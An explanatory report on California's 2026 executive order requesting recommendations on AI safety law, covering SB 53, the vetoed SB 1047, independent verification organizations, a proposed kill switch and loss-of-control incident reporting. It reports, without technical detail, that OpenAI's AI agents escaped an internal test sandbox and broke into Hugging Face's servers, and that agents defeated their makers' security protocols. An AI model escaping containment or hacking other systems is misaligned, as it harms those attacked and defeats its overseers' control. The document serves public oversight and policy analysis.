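# California's two-month expert review of AI safety law under Governor Newsom's order of September 2026

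## California's AI safety laws before September 2026

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-9-26. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) two months to consult national experts and recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. It covered independent verifiers working on site at AI companies, checks on the safety documents that companies file, a "kill switch" for the most powerful models, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The recommendations came out on 18 November 2026 in a report titled "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond".

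Most of what the order proposed to change is in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), it made California the first state with broad safety and transparency requirements for developers of advanced AI. The act requires those developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report the most serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to allow outside checks. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required both outside checks and a means of shutting models down.

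### Who the law covers

The act's scope depends on how many arithmetic operations are used to train an AI model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, including any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

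The act uses computing power as a rough guide to what a model can do, and revenue as a rough guide to who can afford the compliance work. The Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too and would then need a further law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027, but it cannot make the changes itself. Earlier drafts gave the Attorney General power to write rules on the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final version removed that power.

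The act also addresses a narrow range of harms, which does not include, for example, a chatbot misleading millions of voters. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

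### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training passed the same threshold of 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, the developer would have had to add cybersecurity protections, build a way to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit report. A new Board of Frontier Models within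 GovOps would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

Both chambers passed the bill in the last days of August 2024. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026 that eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom to oppose it, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so it would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted regulation to follow from "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about what they can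 do and how fast that is changing. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Wiener's office, described the veto as a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

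Newsom's objection to regulating by size had less effect than his call for evidence. The law he signed a year later still regulates by size. It has the same computing threshold, and it reserves most of its duties for companies above a revenue threshold.

### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office named three people to help the state design better rules: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

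In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offered eight principles and took no position on any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". In the principles on evidence, they argued that a legislature need not wait for observed harm, because modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries are evidence too. That was a fairly direct answer to the members of Congress who had called the risks hypothetical. They also argued that early choices deserve care because they tend to lock in what comes later.

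The other principles are closer to a design for a law. The group found AI companies opaque in important respects and wanted them to publish more about their safety practices and testing. It also recommended whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outsiders who test models, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. It proposed setting thresholds for whom the rules cover, which the state should be able to revise. The group concluded from case studies of consumer products and energy that a government can rely on an industry's expertise, provided it also has robust ways to verify the industry's claims independently.

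SB 53 follows the report closely, and one of the act's opening findings repeats the report's fourth principle word for word. The act includes publication duties, incident reports, whistleblower protection and adjustable thresholds, but mostly omits independent verification. An earlier version had required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing two weeks before the signing, lists the audits first among the provisions removed to meet opponents' concerns. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's staff called the result "a very light-touch approach". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and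 several other business associations would accept it only with further changes. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, supported it.

### What SB 53 requires

The central duty falls on large frontier developers alone. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"), the document in which the company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework has to address ten topics. They include:

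- the capability thresholds at which the company starts to treat a model as potentially catastrophic, and what it does when a model crosses one;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering;
- the risks of using the company's own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

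The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill wrote into law the commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily, which is a fair description of the duty. The act makes it a violation for a company to break its own published promises, but sets no minimum standard of safety. One drawback is that companies can make compliance easier by keeping their promises vague.

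Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only needs to give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card, the technical document that customarily accompanies a new model.

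Developers must also file two kinds of reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), both exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow and mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

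The act also protects some whistleblowers. A "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, including by removing contractors, and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The title overstates the problem somewhat,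 because California's general whistleblower statute still protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. However, neither law protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. They apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or file a required document, fail to report an incident, breach their own framework, or make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act.

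### How companies vouch for themselves

Under these rules, nearly all the evidence about a company's safety comes from the company. It writes the framework, runs the assessments, summarises the results and initially decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 has no clause like the one in SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General see the full safety protocol on request. A large developer must disclose how far third parties took part in its testing, but the law does not require it to involve any.

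Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concluded that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the act supports this criticism, though the group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model and had reason to emphasize its faults. The same document quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

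The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a strong argument against writing detailed safety standards into a statute, but a much weaker one against verification, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without the state prescribing what the framework should contain.

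### The first year

The fullest assessment of SB 53's start is the Carnegie Endowment paper *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead author is Scott Singer. It calls the law "a critical first step" and locates its main value in the evidence it produces. Policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. Making companies disclose what they know is meant to ease that dilemma. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Yet much remained undecided a year after the signing, including how detailed a safety framework has to be and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. *Trust but Verify* also recommends that California build up its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

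Several of these authors helped write the 2025 report, so they were partly evaluating their own design. Cuéllar, who co-led that report, has since moved to Anthropic, and another member of the writing group now works at Cal OES. The weaknesses they list are therefore stronger evidence than their praise.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained at the time that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official confirmed that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was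 unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, just over seven months after it took effect.

OpenAI controlled what outsiders could learn about the break-in. It gave access to two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Mission Local reported that it confined them to an 18-day window, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The groups also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible but not certain, because the bill counted a model acting on its own as a reportable incident only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. The bill would more clearly have required an outside audit, since the duty to hire an auditor would have begun that January.

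Newsom had by then signed two further laws on outside auditors, neither of which makes an audit compulsory. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations that companies may choose to use, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029.

Meanwhile, alarm was growing. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. In early September, Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking the companies for an industry-wide safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes the legislators calling the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us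 all". OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, were now publicly asking California to strengthen SB 53.

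## What the order asked for, from whom and by when

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* nine days after the two laws on outside auditors. The order gives his reasons in fifteen clauses beginning "whereas" and his instructions in three numbered paragraphs. All the instructions are addressed to one state agency, GovOps, and none to an AI company.

### The reasons Newsom gave

The "whereas" clauses of an executive order, or recitals, explain why a governor is acting and can help readers interpret the order, but they impose no requirements. Many of the recitals in Newsom's order list what California had already done, including the 2025 expert report, SB 53 and an earlier order on the state's own use of AI. Newsom also argues that regulation and growth are compatible, and points out that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. That number is weak support for his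 argument, because SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months.

One recital describes the events behind the order. It mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their makers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It names no companies. The next recitals cite calls from within the industry for slower development and stricter rules, and blame the president and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action.

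The order gives no instructions on some of these concerns. Newsom writes that California should explore ways to share the economic benefits of AI with affected workers, but the order tells no agency to do so. The instructions don't mention bioweapons either, but they cover them indirectly by proposing that outsiders check the companies' risk assessments, which already have to address bioweapons.

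### Three instructions to GovOps

Two of the instructions speed up work that the Legislature had already assigned to GovOps. The other asks for recommendations on new law.

| Instruction | Responsible agency | Deadline in the order | Deadline in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations (Government Code section 8898.1) | GovOps | 1 May 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
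| Complete the duties in subdivision (a) of Government Code section 11549.82, on the register of AI auditors, and begin those in subdivision (b) | GovOps | 1 December 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Submit recommendations on changes to AI safety law | GovOps, consulting Cal OES and national experts | 16 November 2026 | None |

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gave GovOps until the start of 2028 to write the rules for recognising independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI models for safety risks. The order moves that deadline up eight months, leaving the agency about seven and a half months from the signing instead of more than fifteen. GovOps must still convene the working groups that SB 813 requires, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

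The order brings the register of AI auditors forward by thirteen months from the date in the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Newsom did not need the Legislature's consent for either change, because both statutes set a latest date and an agency can comply by finishing early. But he could not speed up the duties that AB 1405 places on private auditors. The ban on conducting certain AI audits without registering still begins on 1 January 2029. If GovOps meets the new deadline, California will have a register thirteen months before auditors have to be on it.

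The order also sets no date for recognising the first IVO. GovOps must publish the application rules by May 2027, and organisations can apply only once it has. Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so both accelerated deadlines fall under his successor, who could withdraw the order and restore the dates in the statutes.

### The request for recommendations

The instruction that led to the November report is a single long sentence, and several of its phrases matter.

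GovOps alone must submit recommendations to the governor's office. It must consult Cal OES but does not need its approval. The order does not require anyone to publish the recommendations or send them to the Legislature.

GovOps must also develop the recommendations "in consultation with national experts". The order does not name the experts, set their number or specify how to choose them. It creates no panel and requires no public hearing or comment period. Newsom named four advisers on 23 September. GovOps must listen to the advisers but can reject their advice, so it is responsible for the recommendations, including any the advisers disagreed with.

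The recommendations have to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amendments to existing AI safety and security laws. The sensible reading is that GovOps should examine whether anyone could do what an amendment would require, and whether doing it would make people safer. A feasible requirement may not be effective. For example, a company can easily give an auditor a desk in its laboratory, but the auditor may still miss a dangerous flaw in a model. On this reading, GovOps was free to conclude that a proposal would not work. The order does not specifically require the recommendations to cover cost, or whether an amendment would conflict with federal law.

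The order then lists four questions as a minimum, introducing them with "including at least the following." GovOps went beyond these four. The governor's summary of the November report, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also includes safety standards set by the state and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

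### The four questions

GovOps had to assess at least these possible changes to the law:

- **(a)** requiring all large frontier developers to "embed designated independent verification organizations onsite in their labs" for periodic audits and evaluations;
- **(b)** requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that "frontier AI companies" have to file, under standards that an IVO has found adequate;
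- **(c)** requiring "the creation of a 'kill switch' for frontier models", with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that the switch works;
- **(d)** updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those recently reported from large frontier developers.

The questions differ in whom they would cover. On-site verifiers would go only to large frontier developers. The question about filings refers to "frontier AI companies", a term SB 53 does not define. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, and it is unclear whether those would need checking. The kill-switch question does not mention developers, so read literally, it covers every frontier model, whatever the size of the company that trained it.

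The wording leaves other choices open. Under question (b), an IVO would judge whether the standards are adequate, but the order does not specify who would then check the documents against them. Question (c) does not define a kill switch, a term Newsom kept in quotation marks, or specify who could decide to use it. A company might have to build one and keep sole control of it, or the state might gain the power to order a shutdown. The incident question is more definite, because a new definition fails if it still leaves out the recent incidents.

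Three of the four questions rely on IVOs, but when Newsom signed the order California had not recognised any or even written the application form. GovOps had to judge in November 2026 how well these organisations might work inside AI laboratories, about half a year before its own deadline for deciding who would qualify. The proposals would also change the compromise the Legislature had just reached in SB 813, which leaves the use of an IVO voluntary. Newsom was asking about making it compulsory.

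### Fifty-nine days

GovOps had 59 days from the signing to the deadline, and 54 from the day Newsom named the advisers. That is short by the standards of his other AI orders. Executive Order N-5-26 (2026), on how the state buys AI, gave the same agency 120 days to recommend changes to the rules on contractors. StateScoop reported that a later order on AI and jobs allowed 180 days for recommendations on updating the state's mass-layoff notice law. The expert group that Newsom set up when he vetoed SB 1047 took more than eight months.

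The comparison with that expert group is a little unfair to GovOps, because the group had to work out principles for a whole field and GovOps started with four specific proposals. Two of them, outside audits and a means of shutdown, had already been through the Legislature in SB 1047. Still, 54 days is not long for outside advisers to examine whether a shutdown mechanism would work, particularly if they needed technical information from the companies.

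Newsom probably chose the 16 November deadline for political reasons. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that recommendations by then could form the basis of a special legislative session, an idea Newsom had raised the day before he signed the order. The governor's office released the November report on 18 November, but GovOps may still have met the deadline, which was for submitting the recommendations to the governor.

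### What legal force it has

The order took effect immediately and binds GovOps, which is part of the governor's administration. Under its closing paragraph, the order does not create "any rights or benefits" enforceable against the state. If GovOps had missed the November deadline, neither a resident nor an AI company could have used the order to make a court intervene.

The order of 18 September imposed no new duties on AI companies, so it contains no penalties for them. They did not have to admit a verifier, build a kill switch or report any incident that SB 53 did not already cover. Companies did learn from the order which requirements the governor was considering and when to expect proposals. Making any of the four ideas compulsory would take a further change in the law.

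### How the press described it

Some news coverage overstated the order's force. Cirrone's report for Fox Business was headlined *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (2026), though Fox Business's own description of the article called the switch "proposed". The summary above Kuang's article for CalMatters described an order to "develop safety regulations", which can bind a company, but the article itself correctly called them recommendations, which cannot. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026), on the local news site MyNewsLA, said companies could face kill-switch requirements "under" the order, but only a later law could impose them.

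Other outlets described the switch more carefully. China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reported that Newsom had told agencies to "advance plans" for one, which is more accurate but still assumes that GovOps would favour the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) said that the order "does not require a shutoff yet".

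CBS News was wrong about the panel, however, and it was not the only outlet to make the mistake. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) reported that the order called for a panel to form. CNN's *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) reported that it required "an expert committee" to provide guidelines within two months. The mistake probably came from the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), which announced that the order "convenes a group of world-leading experts" to provide a guide. Newsom did assemble a group five days later, so these reports were roughly right about what would happen but wrong about who had to produce the recommendations.

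The same release makes a more serious error by listing "requiring independent third parties to write safety plans" for frontier AI companies among the proposals under consideration. The order contains no such proposal. It asks about verifying documents that the companies write themselves, and a verifier that had written a company's safety plan could hardly give an independent opinion of it. When the governor's office named the advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), it said the third parties' task was to "verify safety frameworks", which is consistent with the order.

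The order's instructions concern frontier models and the companies that develop them, rather than AI agents. Agents caused the incidents that alarmed the public, but the word appears only in the order's recitals. An agent is a system built around a model, and the business running it may be a customer of the company that trained the model. None of the four questions addresses what that customer should have to do. The question about loss-of-control incidents comes closest to covering agents, because it concerns what an AI system did, but it is about incidents that AI companies must report.

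## The advisers and agencies behind the recommendations

GovOps, headed by Secretary Nick Maduros, had about eight weeks to answer the order's four questions. On 23 September 2026, Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as its outside advisers. GovOps consulted them and Cal OES, the emergency-services office that receives AI incident reports. Most of the public evidence about how they worked comes from the governor's office, which also promoted the result.

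### The four advisers

Hadfield's field is the closest to the order's subject. The Governor of California's announcement described her as a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and on new legal, regulatory and technical systems for AI. She is also on the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. She had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private bodies to oversee AI companies, an idea that California's IVOs closely resemble. GovOps therefore had an adviser who knew the model well but was hardly a neutral judge of whether it would work. Andrew Freedman, who wants governments to make IVOs compulsory, called the November report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and congratulated Hadfield by name in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection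 of reactions to the report.

Reich is a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier science and technology. He had been a senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute, which the federal government set up to test advanced models. This role is the closest link to frontier-model testing in the four biographies, though advising the institute is different from running its tests. When Newsom named him, Reich said he hoped to "accelerate the scientific practice of AI testing and evaluation". His aim implies that the practice still needs development, which is a problem for any law that relies on it.

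Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. In her first statement, she called independent verification, AI auditing and mandatory transparency "durable institutional mechanisms" for governing fast-moving technology. So she endorsed the general approach of the order's first two questions before GovOps reported on whether either proposal was feasible.

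Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later the first White House Chief Digital Officer. He sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity. He was the only adviser to mention shutdown in his first statement. He listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. He was more careful than the governor's office, whose headline that day was already about "advancing creation" of a kill switch.

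None of the four expressed doubt about stricter oversight, and Nelson said the question was how to govern AI, not whether to. They all made these statements in the announcement of their own appointment, where nobody would expect much criticism. But since Newsom asked about "potential efficacy" in his order, GovOps would have benefited from at least one adviser inclined to argue that the proposals would fail.

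### Expertise the group lacked

The governor's office described the advisers as experts "at the intersection of technology, policy, and governance". Their biographies show much more experience in policy and governance than in the technology. None lists training a frontier model, trying to break one in a safety test, or operating the data centres that these models run on.

A panel of this kind is well suited to deciding who should check a company's filings, which is largely a matter of institutional design. The kill switch requires more engineering knowledge, because someone has to work out where copies of a model are running and what else would stop if they were turned off. So does a cap on recursive self-improvement, which GovOps itself added to the order's questions. To design one, GovOps would need to know how companies use AI in their own research, and most of that information is inside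 the companies.

The choice of advisers also avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, since none of the four biographies lists a current job at a frontier developer. Most people with recent hands-on experience of frontier models work for the companies that the new rules would cover, or depend on those companies for access.

To fill the gap, the governor's office said the group would "engage with leading technical researchers working on AI safety", but did not name them. When it described in November whom GovOps had consulted, it listed the four advisers and Cal OES but no technical researchers. The advisers may well have spoken to several, but readers cannot give the report more weight for technical advice without knowing whom the advisers asked, or about what.

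### What GovOps and Cal OES brought to the review

GovOps oversees departments that handle the state's internal business, such as purchasing and technology. It has little experience regulating safety, but the Legislature had just made it responsible for recognising IVOs under SB 813 and registering AI auditors under AB 1405. Its staff therefore had to judge whether the state should make IVOs compulsory while they were still setting up the voluntary scheme. They were well placed to know what the agency could administer and how soon, but they also had some interest in concluding that their scheme could take on more.

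Companies' reports to Cal OES are confidential, so the agency had information that the academics could not easily get. It could tell GovOps what companies were reporting under the existing definition of a critical safety incident. Its staff also knew that the definition had not covered the Hugging Face break-in.

Kuang reported in September that Newsom was seeking recommendations from both GovOps and Cal OES. This overstates Cal OES's role, since Newsom's order only required GovOps to consult it. The governor's office later confirmed that GovOps had consulted Cal OES, but did not describe what Cal OES advised or whether GovOps followed the advice.

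### Whose report it is

Accounts of the November report disagree about who produced it. In a CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost republished as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), Khari Johnson wrote that the recommendations were "drawn up by a panel of experts". Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also credited "Governor Newsom's panel". AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, thanked both the state agencies and the independent experts.

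The governor's release of 18 November gives GovOps the main role. It says the agency consulted the expert group and Cal OES "in developing this report", and that the experts "advised on" it. But the release also says the order "convened a group of experts to recommend updates" to the law, and Johnson and Becerra could reasonably have got their version from that sentence.

The report is best attributed to GovOps, which the order made responsible for the recommendations. The governor's office says GovOps developed them, and the agency published the report on its website. Johnson may still be right in a narrower sense, because the advisers could have drafted much of the text. The governor's account does not show who wrote which parts.

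Who wrote the proposals affects how much weight they deserve. If the panel had drawn them up, each would presumably have the backing of four named experts. The governor's account supports only the weaker conclusion that a state agency made the proposals after hearing from those experts. Nelson and Reich both called for stronger oversight when the report came out, but in the comments quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), neither endorses a particular recommendation, such as a cap on recursive self-improvement.

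### From 23 September to 18 November

GovOps seems to have done most of the work in private. When the governor's office announced the group and later the report, it described no GovOps hearing, published draft, comment period or submissions from AI companies. Officials may still have consulted the companies informally, since it would have been hard to assess on-site verifiers without asking the firms that would have to admit them.

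Californians could comment on AI policy, though not on these proposals, through Engaged California, the state's online programme for gathering residents' views. It opened statewide in May, four months before the order, and Newsom released the results on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted to compel companies to "open up their black box". The programme's themes are too broad to help anyone decide how an emergency shutdown should work.

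The Legislature held a more relevant discussion, also outside the GovOps review. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported in late October that legislators had questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the two groups that had examined the OpenAI break-in, told a state Senate hearing that month that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the companies they study. Johnson reported this testimony alongside the November report's recommendation that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. The testimony supports the recommendation, but Johnson did not report that one led to the other.

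On 10 November, Ziosi and twelve co-authors published *Trust but Verify*, their assessment of how California was carrying out SB 53. It covered many of the same topics as the review, but it came out six days before the deadline, so it could have had little effect on the recommendations unless GovOps had seen a draft.

Newsom released the report in Washington, D.C., on Wednesday 18 November, two days after the deadline for GovOps to submit its recommendations to his office. GovOps may have finished on time and Newsom may have held the report for his trip, but the governor's office did not announce when it received the recommendations. A two-day delay would have made no practical difference, because legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

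### Comparison with the 2024–25 working group

Newsom had a more open model available in the working group he set up after vetoing SB 1047.

| | Working group of 2024–25 | Review of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Three leaders and a wider group of writers | Four advisers |
| Who was responsible for the text | The experts | GovOps |
| Time from naming the experts to publication | 261 days | 56 days |
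| Published draft | Yes, on 18 March 2025 | None announced |
| Public comment | Yes, on the draft | None announced |
| Product | General principles, with no position on any bill | Specific changes to state law |

The earlier group's leaders also had more technical expertise. Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist, and Jennifer Tour Chayes led a college of computing. They and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar were named as authors on a draft that appeared after 170 days. Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) invited academics, experts and other stakeholders to comment on it. The final version followed 91 days later, a longer period than GovOps had for its whole review. On publication, the Governor of California (2025) thanked "the experts and academics who responded to my call".

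The main benefit of the shorter process was that the Legislature had proposals before its December return, while the break-ins were still fresh in the public's mind. If the 2026 review had taken 261 days from the naming of the advisers, it would have ended in June 2027, five months after Newsom leaves office.

Privacy could also have helped. Cal OES could discuss confidential filings with GovOps, and researchers could explain, without publishing instructions, how a model might evade a shutdown. Companies also had no public draft to campaign against, though they can still lobby the Legislature, where opponents of SB 53 got its audit requirement removed in 2025.

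Without a public draft, outsiders could not correct the proposals before the governor endorsed them. With one, an engineer could have pointed out that a shutdown requirement would not work on certain systems, or a company could have shown that a reporting deadline was too short. GovOps could then have changed the text without embarrassing anyone. By the time critics could read the November report, Newsom was already presenting it in Washington as a model for the country.

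The report also leaves the Legislature to make difficult choices about who selects the IVOs and who pays them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted this while praising the report in the reactions that the Governor collected. He considered it an encouraging sign, and GovOps may have left the choices open deliberately. But these choices largely determine how independent a verifier can be, and a comment period would have been a good time to get evidence on them.

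Companies, engineers and residents can still scrutinize any bill based on the report by testifying at legislative hearings. That makes the rushed process easier to defend as a way to produce proposals quickly, but its value as an assessment of technical feasibility is harder to defend because the governor's office has not identified the technical researchers who were supposed to inform it.

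## Independent verification of AI companies

California has two new laws on outside auditors of AI, but neither requires a company to give an auditor access. Question (a) in Newsom's order was whether every large frontier developer should have verifiers working on site. Question (b) was whether outsiders should check the safety documents that companies file. Whether a law based on either idea would make anyone safer depends on what the verifiers are allowed to see, how competent they are, who chooses and pays them, and what standards they use to judge a company.

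### Auditors and verification organizations

The enacted text of SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces on its Digital Democracy site, defines an AI auditor as a person or organisation, possibly a university or a nonprofit, that conducts a "covered AI audit" on behalf of a third party. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor that GovOps has recognised as having expertise in assessing the risks of an AI model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

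An ordinary auditor looks mainly at a company's procedures, but an IVO also has to understand the model. The act defines an IVO as someone who conducts compliance audits, yet another clause lets an IVO register without conducting them. The Legislature probably wanted to allow for research groups that test models but don't want to do compliance work. GovOps will have to resolve this inconsistency when it writes the application rules.

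From 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered audit without registering with GovOps, according to the official digest on CalMatters. A registered auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law, and may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. Members of the public can report misconduct to GovOps, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

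The rules on moving between auditor and company became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. It also has a general ban on interests and relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but an auditor could apparently apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

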